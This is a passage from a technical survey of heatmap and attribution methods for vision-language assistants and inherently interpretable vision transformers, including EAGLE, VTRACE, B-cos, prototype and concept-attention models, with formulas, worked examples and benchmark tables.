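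$$\mathcal F(S)=\sum_t p(y_t\mid S,q,y_{<t})+\sum_t\big(1-p(y_t\mid V\setminus S,q,y_{<t})\big)$$

If one region alone gives "cat" a probability of 0.7, and removing that region from the full image lowers the probability to 0.2, EAGLE gives the region a score of 0.7 + (1 − 0.2) = 1.5. EAGLE starts with the highest-scoring region, then repeatedly adds the region that most increases the score of the set. For 64 regions, it must score 2,080 candidate sets.

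The 2025 study *Where do large vision-language models look at when answering questions?* adapted iGOS++, which uses gradients to optimize a mask over the image, and applied it to words that depend visibly on the image. EAGLE's baselines include this method and LLaVA-CAM, a smoothed version of Grad-CAM for word probabilities. The table shows results for object words in COCO captions, with the pointing game scored against exact outlines.

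| Model and method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Pointing game | Seconds per map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-CAM | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.12 | 17 |
| LLaVA-1.5, iGOS++ | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 34 |
| LLaVA-1.5, TAM | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.14 | 2 |
| LLaVA-1.5, EAGLE | 0.64 | 0.20 | 0.78 | 283 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, LLaVA-CAM | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.14 | 25 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, iGOS++ | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 53 |
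| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, TAM | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, EAGLE | 0.81 | 0.21 | 0.74 | 436 |

The two halves of EAGLE's objective are nearly the same as the insertion and deletion tests, so its scores on those tests are not independent evidence. EAGLE also scores highest on the pointing game, which is a fairer comparison. TAM's pointing-game score is far lower on LLaVA-1.5 than on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, so its success on one assistant may not carry over to another.

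### Evidence that passes through earlier words

Many newer assistants write out their reasoning before the final answer. For example, an officer's cap in a photograph might lead the assistant to write "badge" in its reasoning, and that word might then lead it to answer "police". A heatmap that traces only the direct link from the image to "police" would leave out most of the cap's effect.

Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Evidence*, add up every such path. Their method, VTRACE, first builds a matrix $W$ of direct links between tokens. Each link measures how well what one token supplies through attention aligns with the full attention update at another. To reduce the effect of content that all image tokens or all text tokens share, the method first subtracts the average for that type. With $W$ scaled so that its largest entry is 1, and with $\gamma$ controlling how much longer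 paths count, the total over all paths is

$$R=\gamma W+\gamma^2W^2+\gamma^3W^3+\dots=(I-\gamma W)^{-1}-I$$

The sum has a finite number of terms because links only run forward in the text. If the patch showing a cap has a direct link of 0.1 to "police" and a link of 0.5 to "badge", and "badge" has a link of 0.8 to "police", then with $\gamma=1$ the patch's total is 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.5. In one photograph, the patch on an officer's cap ranked 164th of 176 by direct links and 2nd by the total over all paths. As in rollout, evidence along one path cannot cancel evidence along another.

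To rank image and text tokens together, VTRACE also masks the image, the text and then both. If these reduce the log probability of the answer by 6, 4 and 12, the Shapley values are 7 for the image and 5 for the text. VTRACE then rescales the image tokens to match that ratio.

On MMStar, a set of questions that require the image, VTRACE scored 0.600 on insertion and 0.352 on deletion with Qwen3-VL-8B when only image tokens were removed. AttnLRP came next with 0.563 and 0.384, and rollout scored 0.539 and 0.439. AttnLRP had done poorly in Li and colleagues' localization test, which again suggests that different maps score well on the two kinds of test, although the tests also used different assistants.

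VTRACE's results depended most on tracing paths. Without path tracing, the average insertion score for image tokens fell from 0.631 to 0.578. Removing the rescaling lowered the joint image-and-text score only from 0.610 to 0.602.

These methods assume that the assistant writes from left to right. Some newer assistants use diffusion to refine all the words of an answer over several rounds. *Diffusion-CAM* (2026) argues that heatmaps for these models must come from the intermediate rounds.

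### Answers that need little from the image

Removal tests suggest that much of a typical answer comes from the text. Chen and colleagues scored LLaVA-1.5's full answers to questions from MMVP, a benchmark of visual details. Even with EAGLE's ranking, the insertion score was 0.80 and the deletion score was 0.75, so the words remained likely in either test. For sensitive tokens alone, the scores were 0.69 and 0.50.

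Bousselham and colleagues' results for VQAv2, a set of general questions about photographs, are similar. Under their formula, a heatmap scores 0.90 if removing its top pixels changes nothing. All eight methods scored between 0.88 and 0.93 on LLaVA-1.5. Either every heatmap missed the important regions, or the model could predict most correct answers almost as well without them.

Keeping the answer text fixed adds to this effect. If a caption mentions a dog twice, the model can predict the second "dog" from the first even after the dog is removed from the image. A deletion test on the full caption will then understate how much the assistant depended on the image when it first wrote the word.

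Yuan and colleagues also compared correct and incorrect answers. With VTRACE's ranking of image tokens, the deletion score was 0.333 for correct answers and 0.398 for incorrect ones. The incorrect answers may have depended less on the highlighted patches, though the questions differed too. When the test removed both image and text tokens, the scores were almost equal (0.171 and 0.176).

For some words, particular image tokens are necessary. *(How) Do MLLMs Report Bistable Images Like Humans?* (2026) examines drawings that can be seen in two ways, such as a bird or a rabbit. The researchers found image tokens whose intermediate vectors already predicted one of the two words. Removing the information in those tokens reduced the probability of that word to nearly zero.

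Removing image regions can also expose the cause of a mistake. Chen and colleagues studied wrong yes-or-no answers about whether an object was present, and used EAGLE to find regions that worked against the correct answer. In one image, LLaVA-1.5 reported a snowboard because of a surfboard. In another, InternVL3.5 missed a spoon partly hidden behind a fork until the head of the fork was removed. When at most 10% of the regions could be removed, EAGLE corrected about twice as many answers as the best competing method. The procedure requires knowing the correct answer beforehand, so it can only diagnose errors that have already been identified.

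### When the weights are closed

Relative attention, TAM, AtMan, DEX-AR and VTRACE all need access to the model's internal values. EAGLE needs only the probabilities the model assigns to chosen words, given an altered image and a fixed beginning of the answer. Some interfaces don't provide even these probabilities. Chen and colleagues tested EAGLE only on open models.

A user whose interface returns only text can still ask for a one-word answer, cover one region at a time and count how often the answer changes. Dividing the image into 16 regions and asking 20 times for each takes 320 requests. The standard error of each frequency can be as high as 0.11, so only large effects will be clear. Covering pixels also leaves a visible shape, which can be informative, as with the earlier blacked-out goldfish.

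Adding an enlarged crop instead tests whether the assistant had missed a detail. When Zhang and colleagues did this with GPT-4o, its accuracy on small text rose by about 10 percentage points. They knew where the correct text was, but a user may not, so they also tried using separate vision models to choose the crop, though only for open assistants. Crops chosen with CLIP, the object detector YOLO or the segmentation model SAM raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy by 0.8 to 1.6 points, compared with 7.4 points for crops chosen using its own relative attention.

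A user could also run an open assistant on the same image and draw its heatmap, but that would explain only the open assistant's answer. If the user asks the closed assistant to mark the region it used, the mark is another generated answer, which the user can check by covering that region and asking the original question again.

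## Vision transformers built to explain themselves

Most heatmap methods estimate which parts of an image a trained model used, and these estimates need testing. Some researchers instead build models whose explanations are part of the computation. These models compute the class score as a sum or comparison that can be displayed directly, without estimation. For a heatmap, this requires that the displayed values determine the score and that each value depends on the pixels at its location. The second requirement is harder to meet in a transformer because attention mixes information from different patches.

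### B-cos transformers

An ordinary neuron computes the dot product of its weights $w$ and its input $x$. Böhle, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers*, replace it with

$$\text{B-cos}(x;w) = \hat w^\top x\;\,|\cos(x,\hat w)|^{B-1}$$

where $\hat w$ is the weight vector scaled to length 1 and $B$ is a fixed number. With $B = 1$, the neuron is linear. A higher $B$ suppresses the output when the weights and the input point in different directions. For an input of length 10, cosines of 0.9 and 0.3 give outputs of 9 and 3 when $B = 1$, but 8.1 and 0.9 when $B = 2$.

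The output reaches its maximum, the length of the input, only when the input and weight vectors align. Training raises the score of the correct class, so it pushes the weights towards patterns that occur in images of that class.

For a given image, the cosine factor is just a number, so each layer multiplies its input by a matrix that depends on that input. Multiplying the matrices of all $L$ layers gives a single one:

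$$f(x) = W_{1\to L}(x)\,x$$

To draw the heatmap for a class, a program multiplies that class's row of the matrix by the image, entry by entry, and sums the colour channels at each pixel. Böhle and colleagues remove all bias terms, which would add to the score but could not be attributed to any pixel. They also give each pixel six channels, the three colours and their complements, because a black pixel encoded as three zeros could never contribute to the score.

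Attention fits this scheme because, for a given image, it also multiplies the tokens by a matrix. The position embeddings, however, contribute a part of the score that does not come from any pixel, and Böhle and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves the transformer's heatmap incomplete.

The ordinary and B-cos transformers were trained on ImageNet for 90 epochs (passes through the training images). The grid score comes from a four-picture mosaic test like DAVE's, in which a uniform map scores 25. The convolutional stem consists of four convolutional layers placed before the transformer. All figures are percentages.

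| Model | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, B-cos | Grid score, built-in map | Grid score, integrated gradients on B-cos | Grid score, integrated gradients on ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny | 70.3 | 60.0 | 69.8 | 57.6 | 39.8 |
| ViT-Small | 74.4 | 69.2 | 72.1 | 57.1 | 41.2 |
| ViT-Base | 75.3 | 74.4 | 74.6 | 55.2 | 42.1 |
| ViT-Tiny, convolutional stem | 72.6 | 67.3 | 86.8 | 56.5 | 40.4 |
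| ViT-Small, convolutional stem | 75.7 | 74.5 | 87.4 | 57.0 | 41.5 |
| ViT-Base, convolutional stem | 76.8 | 77.1 | 86.5 | 57.9 | 42.0 |

The B-cos version of the smallest model is about 10 points less accurate than the original, but the B-cos Base models are almost as accurate as the originals. Better training might widen the gap for the Base models. Under a longer schedule tuned for ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, the B-cos versions of that network were 4 to 5 points less accurate than the originals.

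The grid scores may also be too high for every method. Böhle and colleagues ran the transformers on overlapping 224-pixel windows of each mosaic, because a whole mosaic would be unlike the input they were trained on. Four of the nine windows contain only one picture, so in those windows the model cannot confuse it with the others.

### What an exact sum leaves open

As with relevance propagation, a score can have more than one exact breakdown. For $y = x_1x_2$ with inputs of 3 and 4, the rows $(4, 0)$ and $(0, 3)$ both give 12 when multiplied by the inputs, but they credit different inputs. In attention, the B-cos map credits only the values, as CP-LRP does, and leaves out whatever made the model attend to a patch. Its contributions sum to the score (apart from the position embeddings), but they do not predict how removing a patch that only directed attention elsewhere would change the score.

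The B-cos map has an advantage over maps of token vectors because it traces each contribution back through every layer to the pixels. It therefore attributes evidence that moved between patches to its original location.

A built-in map can also reveal unwanted behaviour. In some B-cos networks, including a ResNet-18, the heatmaps for every class highlighted the edges of the image. The networks had learned to use the edges to give every class a large positive score, and then to use the object to lower the scores of the wrong classes. The maps were correct but hard to read. Böhle and colleagues changed the training targets so that the networks no longer gained from strongly negative scores, and the maps then concentrated on the objects.

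### Converting and smoothing B-cos models

Training a B-cos model from scratch takes a lot of computation, so Arya, Rao and colleagues (*B-cosification*, 2024) convert pretrained networks into B-cos models and fine-tune them. They report that the converted models are as interpretable as B-cos models trained from scratch and often more accurate, with only a fraction of the training. They also converted a CLIP model using limited data and computation, and it remained competitive at classifying images without task-specific training.

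In 2026, Wróbel and colleagues compared the built-in map with DAVE, which averages a similar calculation over 50 altered copies of the image. The box score is again the energy-based pointing game score, in percent.

| Model | Built-in map, grid | DAVE, grid | Built-in map, box | DAVE, box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-cos ViT | 79.7 | 84.0 | 69.4 | 78.6 |
| B-cos ViT, convolutional stem | 87.7 | 88.4 | 75.6 | 79.6 |

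Both scores measure localization. DAVE probably scores higher because averaging removes contributions that change with small shifts, and the model may have used some of these.

The built-in maps also do less well on ordinary photographs than on mosaics. Chefer and colleagues' 2020 method had a box score of 80.8 on a standard ViT-B, higher than either built-in map. The models differ, so the built-in maps may score lower because the B-cos transformers rely more on the surroundings.

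### Prototype transformers

Prototype models classify an image by comparing its parts with learned examples. ProtoPNet, a 2019 convolutional model, started this line of work. It compares each prototype, a learned vector, with the feature vector at every position, keeps the highest similarity for each prototype and adds these up to score each class. To show which part of the image matched a prototype, it enlarges the grid of similarities and draws a box around the highest values.

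Xue, Huang and colleagues (2022) found in *ProtoPFormer* that the prototype method works poorly when applied directly to a ViT, because the background often activates the prototypes. They attribute this to the transformer's ability to connect distant patches. ProtoPFormer trains local prototypes to concentrate on parts of the object and learns global prototypes from class tokens.

Ma, Donnelly and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Image Classification with Adaptive Prototype-based Vision Transformers*, object that a class token has no image location to display. They also criticize ProtoPFormer, by Xue and colleagues, for leaving out projection, the step that replaces each learned prototype with the closest patch vector from a training image. Xue and colleagues left it out because it lowered accuracy. But without projection, the nearest training patch may be arbitrarily far from the prototype,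 so showing that patch doesn't explain the score.

Their own model, ProtoViT, includes projection. Each prototype consists of $K$ smaller vectors, which can match patches in a flexible arrangement. The model repeatedly picks the vector and patch with the highest cosine similarity, removes both from the search and looks for the next pair within a fixed distance of the last. It also learns to switch off vectors that a prototype doesn't need. With $m_k$ equal to 1 for a vector in use and 0 otherwise, the prototype's score is

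$$\frac{K}{\sum_k m_k}\sum_{k=1}^{K} m_k\cos(z_{i_k},\,p_k)$$

where $z_{i_k}$ is the patch matched with vector $p_k$. If three of four vectors are in use and their similarities are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the score is 2.4 × 4/3 = 3.2. A final linear layer turns the prototype scores into class scores, so a user can check the arithmetic from the matches onward.

The difficulty is in the vectors that ProtoViT matches. It subtracts the class token from every patch token first:

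$$z_i = z_i^{\text{patch}} - z^{\text{class}}$$

Suppose a patch has the vector (3, 1) in two photographs, whose class tokens are (1, 1) and (3, −1). Subtracting the class token from the patch vector gives (2, 0) in the first photograph and (0, 2) in the second. A prototype vector of (1, 0) then has a similarity of 1 with the patch in the first photograph and 0 in the second. The match therefore depends on the rest of the image, although the display shows only the patch.

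Ma, Donnelly and colleagues intend the subtraction to make the matches more focused, and it might remove information that all the patches share. They report that accuracy drops substantially without the class token. The token could be helping by giving the model a cleaner description of each patch or by adding information about the whole image.

### When a token's position and its pixels disagree

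In *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023) tested whether the box in a prototype explanation contains the pixels that produced the match. For each photograph of a bird, they found the most active prototype and drew the usual box around its match. They then altered only the pixels outside the box, searching for small changes that would weaken the match. If the match depended only on the pixels inside, these changes would have no effect.

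The table gives results for models built on ResNet-34. The shift is 100% minus the overlap between the boxes before and after the changes.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Fall in the prototype's activation | Shift of the box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 76.4% | 68.2% | 23.7% | 24.0% |
| TesNet | 81.6% | 75.8% | 3.4% | 16.0% |
| ProtoPool | 80.8% | 76.0% | 11.2% | 31.8% |
| ProtoTree | 82.5% | 70.4% | 6.5% | 27.7% |
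| ProtoPNet, alignment training | 76.5% | 74.0% | 1.7% | 8.5% |

All four original models depended on pixels outside the box. The changes were worst cases, so they show that outside pixels can affect a match, but not how much they usually do. Some of these pixels may have been just beyond the box's border.

With VGG16 instead of ResNet-34, ProtoPNet's activation fell by only 7.0%. Sacha and colleagues suggest that the drop was smaller because each VGG16 feature draws on a smaller area of the image. The problem could be worse in a ViT, where every token can draw on the whole image from the first block onward, but the benchmark did not include transformers.

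The evidence from transformers is less direct. In Karjauv's Swin experiment, background positions often predicted the object's class, and did so much less often once the object was covered. A theoretical result by Ma, Garg and Lucey describes one way this could happen in a ViT. In their simplified model, each patch gives the class token at least a share $\epsilon$ of its attention in every layer. The largest difference between a patch and the class token, relative to the class token's length, then satisfies

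$$\rho_\ell \le \Big(1-\frac{\epsilon}{2}\Big)^{\ell}\rho_0$$

After 12 layers, the bound is 54% of the starting difference for $\epsilon = 0.1$ and 3% for $\epsilon = 0.5$. The patches therefore become copies of the class token, apart from their length. The model omits feed-forward layers and value matrices, and its class token receives nothing from the patches, so the result shows a tendency but doesn't predict what a trained ViT will do.

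The last row of the table shows that training can reduce the problem. Sacha and colleagues ran each training image a second time with everything outside the matched region hidden, and penalized the model if the similarity map changed. They also covered random rectangles with grey or noise. The second run increased training time by about 40%. Since the penalty needs only a similarity map, it should work for ProtoViT too.

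*Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* (2023) instead calculates the exact area of the image that can affect each feature and chooses layers where this area is small. In a ViT with global attention, this area would be the whole image for every token.

### A query for each class

Attention can also be part of the classifier itself. Paul, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *A Simple Interpretable Transformer for Fine-Grained Image Classification and Analysis*, introduce INTR, which learns one query for each class. The query attends to the image features and collects a vector, and the model compares that vector with a single learned vector $w$ that is the same for all classes. With one attention step and one head, the score of class $c$ is

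$$y^c = \sum_n \alpha^c_n\,s_n, \qquad s_n = w^\top W_v x_n$$

where $\alpha^c_n$ is the attention from class $c$ to patch $n$, $x_n$ is the patch's feature vector and $W_v$ is the value matrix. The patch's value $s_n$ doesn't depend on the class, so a class can beat the others only by attending differently.

Suppose a bird's head, its wing and a branch have values of 5, 2 and 0. A class with attention weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 scores 3.6, and a class with weights of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 scores 1.4.

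This design gives each class its own map, which avoids one objection to raw attention. It only partly avoids another, that attention weights leave out the values. In the example, the second class's map is brightest on the branch, even though the branch contributes nothing to that class's score. Displaying $\alpha^c_n s_n$ would give the exact breakdown of the score, but INTR displays the attention weights.

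Paul and colleagues argue that the attention is faithful because two classes with the same attention would get the same score. This holds for the single step in the formula, but the full model has several decoder layers. In a standard decoder, residual connections carry each query past the attention step, and the class queries also exchange information with one another. Two classes could therefore have identical maps in the last layer and still get different scores. The image features have also passed through a transformer encoder, so the evidence at a bright position may have come from pixels elsewhere in the image.

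INTR's eight attention heads often highlight different traits of a species, and do so consistently across photographs. In one misclassified photograph of a painted bunting, the heads did not highlight their usual traits. The heads' attention maps can help a biologist find distinguishing marks even if they don't fully explain the class score.

Using one query per class takes a lot of computation when there are many classes. *ComFe* (2024) describes a head for pretrained transformers that uses five queries for the whole image and compares the results with learned prototypes for each class, which makes training on ImageNet's 1,000 classes practical. *Prompt-CAM* keeps one learned input per class but feeds these inputs to a pretrained ViT and classifies from the corresponding outputs. It is designed to show the traits that separate similar species, whereas Grad-CAM tends to highlight the whole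 animal.

### Attention to concepts

The Concept Transformer attends to named concepts, such as "black wings". Rigotti, Miksovic and colleagues (2022), in *Attention-Based Interpretability with Concept Transformers*, designed it to replace the classifier at the end of another network. Each of the $P$ patches divides its attention among the concepts. With $\alpha_{pc}$ for the attention from patch $p$ to concept $c$, the score of class $i$ is

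$$y^i = \sum_c \gamma_c\,\beta_{ci}, \qquad \gamma_c = \frac1P\sum_{p=1}^{P}\alpha_{pc}$$

where $\beta_{ci}$ is a learned weight. If four patches give "black wings" attention of 0.9, 0.7, 0 and 0, the concept's score is 0.4. With a weight of 5 for the scarlet tanager, it adds 2.0 to that species' score, of which about 1.1 comes from the first patch.

No later layer processes the attention, so the breakdown is exact for each concept and patch. Rigotti and colleagues also prove that setting a concept's score to zero lowers the probability of the class that the concept favours most. Of these attention-based designs, this one best addresses the objections to raw attention.

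But the proof starts from the concept scores and doesn't cover how the network computed them. During training, a penalty makes the attention match human annotations of where each concept appears:

$$\mathcal L = \mathcal L_{\text{class}} + \lambda\,\|A-H\|_F^2$$

Here $A$ is the table of attention weights, $H$ the table of annotations and $\lambda$ the strength of the penalty. The penalty trains the attention weights to match the annotations, so a map for "black wings" that falls on the wings shows that this training succeeded. The network could still have recognized the species from its red breast and then assigned "black wings" to the wing patches because that species has them. Concepts that describe the whole bird have no heatmap because the model computes them from the class token.

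On photographs of 200 bird species, with 108 concepts, the model reached 88.0% accuracy with the annotations and 76.9% without them. (The paper's text gives the gain as 8.2 points, which doesn't match these figures.) On images of everyday objects, the annotations barely changed accuracy, which was 61.5% with $\lambda = 2$ and 61.2% without the penalty.

The concept scores can help diagnose mistakes. In one photograph, the model mistook a scarlet tanager for a summer tanager. The bird's black upper parts were not fully visible, and the concept for black wings received no attention. *ASCENT-ViT* (2025) extends this type of module to recognize concepts at different sizes.

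### Accuracy, training and evidence compared

The accuracy figures in the next table come from different datasets and cannot rank the designs.

| Design | Test set and accuracy | Training | Support for faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-cos ViT-Base | 74.4% on ImageNet, compared with 75.3% for the ordinary model | 90 epochs from scratch, or cheaper conversion of a pretrained model | Exact sum over pixels, except for position embeddings; attention weights unexplained |
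| ProtoPFormer | Above earlier prototype models | Extra supervision for local prototypes | Similarities feed the classifier, but prototypes match no actual training patch |
| ProtoViT | Generally above earlier prototype models | Four stages on a pretrained ViT | Similarities determine the score, but each match also depends on the class token |
| INTR | Eight datasets of 37 to 525 similar classes | One stage with the standard loss | Argument that holds for a single attention step |
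| Concept Transformer | 88.0% on 200 bird species | One stage, but needs concept annotations | Proof for the concept scores, not for their link to pixels |

On the same bird photographs, Rigotti and colleagues list accuracies of 84.8% for ProtoPNet and 85.1% for B-CNN, a convolutional model without built-in explanations. The Concept Transformer scored higher, but it used concept annotations and a pretrained ViT, so its score doesn't show that explanations improve accuracy.

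Sacha and colleagues' test could be adapted to all five designs by altering only the pixels outside the highlighted area and measuring how much the displayed values change. For INTR and the Concept Transformer, this would test the link between positions and pixels, which their mathematical arguments don't cover.
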